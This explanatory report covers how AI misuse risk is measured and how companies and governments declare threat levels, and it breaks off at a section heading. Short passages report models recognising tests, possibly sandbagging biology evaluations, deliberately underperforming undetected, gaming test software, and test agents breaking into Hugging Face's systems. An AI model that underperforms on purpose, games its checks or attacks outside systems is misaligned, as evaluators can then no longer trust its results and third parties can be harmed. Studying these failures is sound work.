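# Indicators of AI misuse capability and how they compare with declared threat assessments

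## What is assessed when AI misuse is called a threat

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Research on its most severe forms concentrates on cyberattacks and weapons, especially biological weapons. Companies and governments usually describe the danger through declared threat assessments, which are published judgements such as a developer's announcement that its new model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level, or an official's warning that some capability is months away. Indicators are another way to track the danger, and can also be used to check these assessments. An indicator is a quantity or event, defined in advance, that provides evidence that a threat is growing or shrinking. Examples include scores on repeated hacking tests, results of trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI, the number of people who can use a model,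 and the cases of misuse that companies find in their own records.

Declared threat assessments and capability indicators are hard to interpret unless it is clear what they describe, and describing the model alone is too narrow. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, treats misuse risk as the probability of a harm combined with its size. Both depend on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, as well as on the model.

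### The parts of a threat

Before AI, security analysts already had to decide what counts as a threat. According to *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, a primer on threat intelligence, a threat exists only where intent, capability and opportunity come together. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* (2016), written for the security testing of banks, adds that the threat is whoever exploits a software bug or weak password, not the flaw itself. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly describes an AI system's capability as value neutral until an actor's intentions and actions make it risky.

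With AI, it helps to separate opportunity into access to a model and exposure of the target, because different people control them. A model's developer largely decides who has access to it, while the owner of a computer network decides how exposed that network is.

Take an invented case. A criminal gang wants to extort money from a hospital. The hospital's server runs software with a publicly known flaw, and an AI model exists that could help the gang exploit it, though only vetted security firms can use that model. Now change one thing at a time:

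- The gang decides that hospitals attract too much police attention and turns to other victims. The threat to the hospital falls, and nothing about AI has changed.
- A new version of the model needs far less expert guidance. If the gang ever gets hold of it, an attack will be easier.
- Another developer publishes an equally able model as open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. The threat rises overnight although no model has become more capable.
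- The hospital installs the fix for the flaw. The gang, the model and the access are as before, but this way in has closed.

The parts of a threat combine roughly as if multiplied together, so if any one of them is zero, there is no threat. A test score measures only one of these parts.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) separates means, motive and opportunity for insiders, the employees who might abuse their company's unreleased models. Evidence of means comes from dangerous-capability tests and comparisons with public models. Evidence of motive comes from security vetting and records of violations, and evidence of opportunity comes from access counts, logs and the controls around the model. A clean vetting record does not show how much the model could help an insider.

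The same model also matters more to some attackers than to others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes a gate, the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder, which is everything that actor can bring to it: expertise, money, equipment, materials and people. AI can add rungs, but an explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges, while a state programme that already has them may gain a good deal. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing the actor: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. The list does not include intent, which capability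 tests do not measure.

### Misuse capability and uplift

Misuse capability is what an AI system could add to a harmful project if its help were available. A model kept inside a company can therefore have high misuse capability even when there is little threat of outsiders misusing it. Uplift is the difference between an actor's results with AI and the same actor's results without it. It depends on both the model and the user, so the same model can give a novice large uplift and an expert none.

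Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

The gain from AI is measured as HAI/H, where H is the performance of people using ordinary tools such as web search but no AI, and HAI is the performance of people who also have the model. A value of 1 means no gain, and 5 means a fivefold gain. The recommended design also includes a third group, in which the AI works alone, to show whether the human contributed anything beyond passing on the model's output.

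A ratio can mislead when few people succeed unaided. If 2 of 100 participants complete a hard task alone and 10 of 100 complete it with AI, U is 5 and the gain is 8 percentage points. On an easier task the numbers might be 40 and 80, which gives a U of only 2 but a gain of 40 points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms for this reason: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a wholly new capability. This holds only if the true unaided success rate is zero. In a small trial the unaided group may have failed by chance, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite. Publishing both success rates avoids most of these problems.

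The word "uplift" also implies an increase. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the evidence does not always show improvement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the ratio to expected harm instead of task performance. Its figures, which are modelled estimates rather than trial results, show increases in nearly all of its attack scenarios but decreases in one espionage and one ransomware scenario.

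### Why uplift needs a baseline

A trial can compare a new model with no AI at all, with earlier AI, or with every tool already public. The same model may look alarming or harmless depending on the comparison. Developers have not settled on a standard comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models.

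There is a good case for comparing a model with tools that are already public. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, so holding it back would prevent little. The framework also notes that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically.

The case weakens when the "tools already public" are recent AI models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that measuring each model against its predecessors can gradually normalise intolerable risk. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, each increase looks modest, yet the total ends at about 2.6 times its starting value. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a company can withdraw a closed model quickly,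 whereas nobody can recall published weights. A new open model that only matches existing closed ones therefore still adds to the risk, because it makes the capability permanent.

The baseline has to fit the question being asked. A comparison with no AI shows how much AI has changed the threat in total, while a comparison with tools already public shows what one more release would add. An uplift figure without a stated baseline is hard to use for either purpose.

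### The chain from ability to harm

Several things must happen before AI misuse injures a victim. The model must have the ability, someone with bad intent must gain access and attempt to use it, the attack must succeed, and the success must cause harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that causing harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that AI helps with only some of them. A model can be used for many of the steps in a cyberattack because they take place largely online, whereas biological weapons also require materials, laboratories and physical skill.

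| Link | What analysts can observe | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Model ability | Test scores; trials with and without AI | Leading, often before release |
| Access | Who can use the model, at what price and under which safeguards; whether the weights are public | Leading |
| Attempted use | Blocked requests, banned accounts, traces of AI in attack tools | Leading if someone stops the attempt in time |
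| Successful attack | Confirmed break-ins, exploited flaws | Mostly lagging; early only if defenders act before the damage |
| Harm | Money lost, services interrupted, people hurt | Lagging |

Leading indicators change before harm occurs, unlike lagging indicators, so they leave time to act. But predicting harm from them can go wrong at any step between the indicator and the harm. For example, language models could write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, and many researchers expected a surge in phishing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) compared this expectation with reported phishing counts. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and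 then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domain names.

Writing the email was probably not what held phishers back; cheap domains may have mattered more. Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that criminals may instead be slow to adopt new tools, in which case the increase would come later. Their figures stop in 2024, so they don't show how much current models help attackers. They do show that an indicator at the start of the chain can rise steeply while one at the end stays flat.

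Lagging indicators measure events close to the harm, but they come late. They are nearly useless for rare catastrophes, since the count of AI-assisted pandemics will stay at zero until one has already happened. Some attempted misuse is also hidden from developers. Once users run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can no longer see what they attempt, so a low count of attempts may only mean that nobody could count them.

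Analysts can use later evidence of misuse to correct earlier evidence from tests. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends comparing test results with the observed effects of similar models already in use, and recording how past risk predictions turned out. If scores on a test have risen repeatedly without a later rise in misuse, the next rise in scores deserves less weight.

### Indicator, threshold and declaration

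Flood warnings illustrate the difference between an indicator, a threshold and a declaration. If the gauge on a town's bridge shows the river at 3.2 metres, that reading is an indicator. The town's flood mark at 4 metres, together with the rule that the riverside road closes when the water reaches it, is a threshold. If the flood agency then issues a warning after weighing the gauge reading, the rain forecast and the consequences of a false alarm, that warning is a declaration.

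An indicator, a threshold and a declaration can each change without the others. A flood agency may issue a warning when a river is at 3.2 metres because heavy rain is falling upstream, and a town may move its flood mark to 4.5 metres while the river stays where it was. In AI, the indicator might be a model's success rate in attacks on a simulated computer network. The threshold might be a developer's rule that models above a certain ability must have stronger safeguards, and the declaration might be its announcement that a model has reached a named level. A higher declared level can therefore reflect a more capable model, a revised rule or more cautious judges. It can also reflect doubt about what a model can do, rather than a measurement above the threshold. Zhang cites Anthropic's acknowledgement in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately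 resourced state weapons programmes.

Thresholds can also be vague. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. One developer's cyber threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is more specific. It describes a "moderately skilled actor" and sets a baseline of publicly available research and tools. But it requires "material uplift", and the quoted wording gives no number for "material". Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about whether a model met the threshold in the same trial.

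The comparison with a river is limited because a gauge measures the water directly, whereas a benchmark score is only a proxy for what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats scores this way when building risk estimates. Reading a gauge also doesn't affect how the river runs, but frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

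### Four tests of a good indicator

A good indicator is defined in advance, because an analyst who chooses the measure after seeing the results can find almost any trend. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to preregister uplift trials by filing the design and planned analysis with an outside body before collecting data. Zhang wants evaluators to specify the type of attacker in advance too, so that if a test with experts gives a worrying result, nobody can then decide that it was only about novices.

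Others must also be able to repeat the measurement. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to document each evaluation in enough detail to reproduce it, including the prompts and settings. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that companies use different tasks, criteria and reporting, which prevents meaningful comparison. The researchers propose access-controlled records at national AI safety institutes, because full publication could help attackers.

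The third requirement is sensitivity to change. A test is saturated when every model scores near the maximum, and it can then no longer measure improvement. Small trials have a less visible problem, which is that noise can hide a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold gain as an example. A trial sized to detect a fivefold gain could still miss a doubling, so a result of "no significant difference" does not show that a model is safe.

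Last, the indicator must be linked to harm, which is usually the hardest test to pass. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a stand-in only if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks (an R² above 0.25), which is a modest bar. Failure can be more informative than success, because a model that completes one step may still fail at the others. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reasons that a model that cannot do one necessary step will probably not manage the whole task, provided the testers got the best out of it.

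Few indicators do well on all four criteria. A multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge is easy to define and repeat, but it stops distinguishing between models once they score near the maximum, and it is far removed from actual harm. A count of confirmed AI-assisted break-ins reflects harm much more closely, but it depends on what investigators happen to find and how they decide whether AI played a part.

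## How companies and governments declare a threat level

Few indicators are both repeatable and close to actual harm, so companies and governments have to weigh the scores against what the tests leave out. The public sees the result, whether a company's named level or a government's warning, but only part of the evidence behind it.

### From test scores to a system card

A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026 with the company's flagship model, sets out most of the steps from a score to a declared threat level.

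OpenAI starts by testing the model. For each level, it picks several tests and gives each one an "indicative threshold", a score it takes as a sign that the model may have reached that level. In biology, High means the model can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI checked for this with four tests of laboratory know-how and took the thresholds from human experts' scores.

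Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, which lowers its scores without making it less capable. The testers therefore calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On a 60-question test that OpenAI wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific, Astra scored 63% before this adjustment and 90% after it, against a threshold of 80%. It passed three of the four tests and needed the adjustment only for this one. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them.

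People then review the results. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get access. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them. The description does not make clear which determinations the group reviews.

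Outside testers supply evidence but do not choose the level. Astra's testers included SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, an AI security company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as outside evaluators of that model before its release.

The company then announces the level and publishes the card, which can still change. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI corrected one of SecureBio's results in the Astra card, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The score fell from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search during the test while the models in the comparison had not. Astra's declared level stayed the same. A correction of 2.4 points would rarely change a level, but any trend across models plotted with the first figure would be wrong.

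Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, with some passages redacted. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report, so verdicts from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

### Four wordings

Companies word their conclusions in four main ways, and the wordings differ in how much they assert.

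| Wording | What the company is asserting | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Meets" or "reaches" | The model satisfies the written definition of the level | Independent testers, given the same access, cannot reproduce the ability |
| Does not reach | The model falls short of the definition | Someone later demonstrates the ability in the same model |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence is incomplete, and the chance is too high to ignore | Very little, until testing is finished |
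| Treated as reached, as a precaution | The safeguards for that level apply, whether or not the model qualifies | A good trial finds no meaningful help, which would undercut the reason for caution |

"Cannot rule out" can be a sound basis for action. Suppose that extra safeguards cost C, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would cause an expected loss of L. If p is the probability that the model is that dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. If the loss is 50 times the cost, a probability above 2% is enough. A company can therefore be right to act as if a model had reached a level while believing that it probably has not, so its action is not a measurement of the model's capability.

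That misreading is easy to make, because even a single document can word the same conclusion more definitely in one place than in another. In its detailed biology assessment, OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that laboratory trials might change this conclusion. In the summary at the start of the same chapter, OpenAI simply determined that Astra "reaches" High in biology. Someone who read only the summary would think OpenAI had established that Astra reached High, when it had assumed this as a precaution.

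### GPT-5: High without "definitive evidence"

In the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI said it had decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, the family's reasoning model, as High in biology and chemistry and had switched on the safeguards for that level. A model is defined as High if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that gpt-5-thinking could do this, so it applied the level without claiming that the model met it.

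A month earlier OpenAI had used almost the same sentence for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse and carry out tasks on a computer. In June 2025 the company had already described the safeguards and outside testing it was planning as its models approached High in biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Outsiders could not have disproved this declaration because it made no firm claim about the model. They could only have argued that the precaution was excessive. Their best evidence would have been a well-run trial in which novices gained nothing from the model, but OpenAI did not say what result would have persuaded it to drop the level. Thirteen months later, OpenAI still described High as a precaution for Astra. It also used identical wording for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, so readers cannot tell from the level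 whether the newer system was more dangerous.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

The Astra declaration came much faster and with far more evidence. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems (those with extra defences against attack) and build working attacks on those flaws, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

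- **7 August 2026.** OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical. It had reached that view the night before, from several days of preliminary tests and the opinions of experts. The announcement contained no scores. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
- **18 August.** In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) the wording was that "preliminary evidence" suggested Astra "may meet" the threshold.
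- **1 September.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra "meets" it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level.
- **3 September.** OpenAI released Astra and published the system card, with more detail on the tests.

Astra's headline score, 100% on ExploitBench, was the weakest part of the case. ExploitBench is a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI warned that some of those flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI then built a test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, and during it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

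Experts at OpenAI also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. This evidence bears most directly on the definition. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used web browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

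Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model, and its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These findings do not necessarily conflict, because "hardened" and "fully hardened" may describe different targets. But they show that the decision depends heavily on judgement. OpenAI's trials give good evidence that Astra could attack a well-defended product without human guidance. The evidence that it could attack "many" such systems is weaker, at least in what OpenAI has published, and the definition gives no number. A stricter assessor could have seen the same results and stayed with "cannot rule out".

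Outside researchers may eventually be able to check part of the declaration. OpenAI has withheld the names of the products to protect users who have not yet installed fixes, so nobody outside the company can repeat the trials for now. But it has reported the flaws to the products' maintainers. If the maintainers publish details of the flaws after fixing them, other researchers will be able to see how serious they were.

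### Claude Opus 5.5: a judgement by comparison

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic wrote that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2. Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities is different from finding that it has them, and similar wording was used for GPT-5. News reports could easily lose this distinction by shortening the statement to "CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached".

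Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 against CB-2 largely by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it had already judged to fall short of that threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Those weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

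Anthropic had argued similarly before. The blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that the company treated that model as having passed the thresholds that earlier models had passed, but not those that Mythos had not reached. He found this sensible, but asked why Opus 5 needed weaker biological filters than Anthropic's Fable 5 when Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one is a reasonable shortcut when a company releases models every few weeks and cannot repeat every slow trial. It fails if the original judgement was wrong, because the error carries over to the assessment of every later model. When each model's risk is measured against its predecessor's, small differences can also add up over a series of releases. To check the CB-2 verdict on Opus 5.5, an outsider would also have to check the evidence on Mythos 5.1.

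The same summary shows how hard it is to compare companies' threat assessments. In early September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest released models for cyber tasks. Opus 5.5 then matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its card. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 no named cyber level in the summary and said it saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. OpenAI had declared Astra Critical three weeks earlier. The descriptions may differ because the models' capabilities differ, or because the two companies assess different things.

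### Declarations in October and November 2026

On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, along with the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Infobae reported that the model has the same parameters as Astra, with no further training. OpenAI changed only which questions the model will answer and who may use it. It refused 9.4% of the questions on the Gryphon test, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and only approved organisations can use it. OpenAI gave it the same levels as Astra: High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

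The declared level here describes the model rather than the threat, because it did not change even though Rosalind-6 gives more information about sensitive biology than Astra does and is much harder to obtain.

The release also offers a rough check on OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as correct answers. On the Gryphon test, the adjusted score was 90% for Astra and 85% for Rosalind-6, which share the same underlying model. Rosalind-6 refused less, so its adjusted score counts fewer refusals as correct and is probably closer to the model's true score. The gap is only three questions out of 60, so chance could explain it, and both scores are above the 80% threshold.

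OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* followed on 17 November 2026. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "meet" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first public release to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In biology, OpenAI's wording changed from "treat" in 2025 to "meet" in 2026, but thezvi observed that scores on the tests for the High level were slightly lower than the previous model's.

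Lower test scores do not necessarily mean that a model is less capable. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi worried that it might be holding back on the biology tests. This concern has some basis because OpenAI had found that the original Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to do so. The possibility of deliberate underperformance casts more doubt on verdicts of "not reached" than on verdicts of "reached", because a model cannot pass a sound test of an ability it lacks.

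### Government warnings

Government assessors can use secret intelligence about attackers that AI companies mostly lack, but they depend on the companies for early access to new models. The assessors' public statements tend to describe the threat as a whole rather than any particular model.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of British intelligence responsible for cyber defence, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. The NCSC combined classified intelligence with information from industry, universities and public sources, and expressed its conclusions in standard terms of probability. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and attacks more frequent and intense. It considered advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely" before 2027, and said skilled people would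 still have to take part.

The published assessment explains these judgements but does not include the intelligence behind them, so readers cannot retrace the reasoning, though they can compare some of the predictions with events. The claim about fully automated attacks is the easiest to check because it describes a recognisable event and gives a date. One incident already comes close to what it describes. OpenAI acknowledged that AI agents taking a cyber test at the company in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But no criminal or foreign state directed the agents, and experts could disagree about whether the attack was "advanced" in the NCSC's sense.

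Even a clear counterexample would not prove that the NCSC had judged badly, because "unlikely" on the British government's scale means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%. Only a long series of such forecasts can show whether the assessors are reliable. The prediction that attacks would become more frequent is even harder to check, because attacks might have increased without AI.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the cyber threat from AI was months away. Such a warning conveys urgency better than a table of probabilities, and organisations that have been putting off security work may need to hear it. But "months" could mean three or eighteen, and "the threat" could mean a model capable of serious attacks or criminals using one.

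OpenAI's Astra announcement came about two months later. Astra is good evidence that the warning was right if it concerned what models can do, but a laboratory trial does not settle whether it was right about attacks on real victims. A testable version of the warning would need a specific event and a deadline, such as three confirmed break-ins by the end of June 2027 in which AI found the flaw and carried out the attack without expert help.

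### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They wrote it in about three weeks at the request of senators who would soon vote on war. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme, and Energy Department experts disputed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium.

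This claim was much more testable than most AI declarations because it specified a country, types of weapon and, for the nuclear programme, a period of years. But the decisive test came only after the 2003 invasion, when inspectors searched the country and found no stockpiles.

In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts had relied on old assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions and had not made clear how little solid evidence they had. The judgement that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories depended largely on a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, though it thought the climate had discouraged scepticism.

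The Senate Intelligence Committee described two further problems in 2004. Analysts had built new judgements on old ones without carrying over the uncertainty, which the committee called "layering". The unclassified version of the estimate had also dropped many of the caveats and dissents in the secret one, so the public read a more confident document than officials did.

Both problems could arise in AI assessments. Assessors who compare each model with the previous one can lose track of how uncertain the original judgement was, and a summary can change "treated as High" to "reaches High". The comparison with Iraq is limited, because an AI company can test the model it is judging as often as it likes, whereas the analysts of 2002 had almost no direct access to the country. But their estimate recorded which agencies disagreed and why, which a company declaration in the form "we determined"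 does not.

### The colour-coded terror alert

The United States introduced a five-colour terror alert system in March 2002, running from green for a low risk of attack to red for a severe one. In nine years the national level never dropped below yellow, the middle of the scale. Officials raised it to orange several times and used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. Most people could not tell what to do differently when the colour changed, and since the evidence was usually secret, they could not judge whether the change was justified. By 2009 an official review had found that much of the public had lost confidence in the system.

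In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with alerts about particular threats. Each alert was to describe the threat as far as secrecy allowed, recommend steps to take, and expire on a set date unless officials renewed it. Officials therefore had to justify keeping an alert in place, which they never had to do while the level stayed permanently at yellow.

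But the new standard proved hard to meet, and the department issued no alerts in more than four years. In December 2015 it added the bulletin, a looser kind of notice for general trends. Strict rules on evidence can leave officials with no way to pass on a real but unspecific concern.

OpenAI's biology level has been High for every model described here, from ChatGPT agent in 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, although the models changed a great deal. As with the permanent yellow, a level that stays the same for more than a year gives no information about what happened during that time. High does commit the company to particular safeguards, unlike yellow.

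### How much weight a declaration deserves

The best argument for declaring a threat level is that good evidence often arrives too late. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning, which was too little time for anyone to design, run and publish a careful trial with human participants. Declaring early gave OpenAI a reason to pause some of its work and restrict access to the model's most advanced cyber skills, whereas a published benchmark score would not have obliged anyone to act.

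Declarations can also use evidence that would be dangerous to publish. If OpenAI had named the browser and described the attack, outsiders could have checked the claim, but criminals could also have copied the attack. Some secrecy is reasonable when it allows testers to find out what a model can do to real software.

A one-word threat level doesn't show how sure the assessors were. A company might treat one model as Critical because it sees a 5% chance that the label is correct, and another because it sees a 95% chance. The safeguards could be right in both cases, but a government deciding how urgently to protect hospitals would want to know which case applied. Publishing even a rough probability next to the level would help.

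Companies also have an interest in the result, which can favor either a higher or a lower rating. A "Critical" rating advertises a powerful product, while a lower one saves the expense of stronger safeguards. When thezvi praised OpenAI for "admitting" that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement "rather than dodging", he assumed the company would have preferred a lower rating. One way to allow for these motives is to ask whether the declaration hurt the company's own interests. The Astra announcement delayed a flagship product, which makes it more believable. A verdict of "not reached" has no such downside and spares the company extra work, so it needs more published evidence.

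The company that declares a threat level usually also writes its definition, chooses the tests and decides when to replace them. For Astra, OpenAI retired its two tests for High cyber capability because they were saturated. It also dropped two of its three tests for Critical biology, one of which was faulty because some versions of the model had inferred the expected number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test software. OpenAI replaced them with three new tests and set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. Each change was defensible, but together they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a model has moved closer to Critical or only the tests and thresholds have changed.

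OpenAI could make its declarations easier to check, without revealing anything dangerous, by stating in advance what result would change them. It has partly done this for biology, saying that further laboratory trials could lead it to reconsider treating Astra as High, but it has not said how small the benefit to novices would have to be for it to do so.

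## How the quality of threat evidence is graded

When OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, it did not publish an estimate of how likely it was that the model could really help a novice, or of how good its evidence was. Intelligence analysts try to state the two separately, as likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability that an event will happen or a claim is true, and confidence is the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind that probability.

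Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can estimate the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone facing an unfamiliar machine that prints "heads" or "tails" may also guess 50%, but ten results could change that estimate a lot. A government told there is an "even chance" that a model helps novices needs to know which kind of estimate it has been given, because more testing is worth paying for only if the results could still change the estimate.

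### Words and percentages

In 1951 American analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts behind the estimate, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The United States and Britain now attach percentages to words such as "likely". The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

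| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
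| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale. An American reading the NCSC's forecast that fully automated attacks were "unlikely" before 2027 could think the chance was as high as 45%, when the NCSC meant no more than about 35%.

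Some practitioners find seven bands too many. One of them, writing in The Cipher Brief, a US national security outlet, recalled debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the reader only needed to know that it was likely. For catastrophic misuse, however, the scale is too coarse at the low end. The lowest band in the American version covers 1% to 5%, a fivefold difference in expected deaths, and the scale has no word for a chance of one in ten thousand.

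The American rules on confidence came partly out of the Iraq failure. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate was one of several that used confidence terms without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by ordering checks on whether analysts expressed uncertainty properly, and since 2007 the directive has required analysts to give a confidence level and explain its basis. Under the directive, they should also state confidence and likelihood in separate sentences, since readers easily confuse "high confidence" with "high probability". Where appropriate, ODNI wants analysts to name the indicators that would change their uncertainty.

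An assessment in this style is more informative than the word "High". For an imaginary model, it might read: "The model would likely help a novice through this step. Our confidence is low because we have only one company's written tests. A trial in which 200 novices gained nothing would lower our estimate."

British analysts must also separate what they know from what they assume. Under the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, set by the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, they should work out what happens to a judgement if an assumption behind it is wrong. Under these standards, OpenAI would have to list its assumption that Astra would have answered every refused Gryphon question correctly, and add that without that assumption the model falls below the threshold on that test.

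### Grading a source and its report

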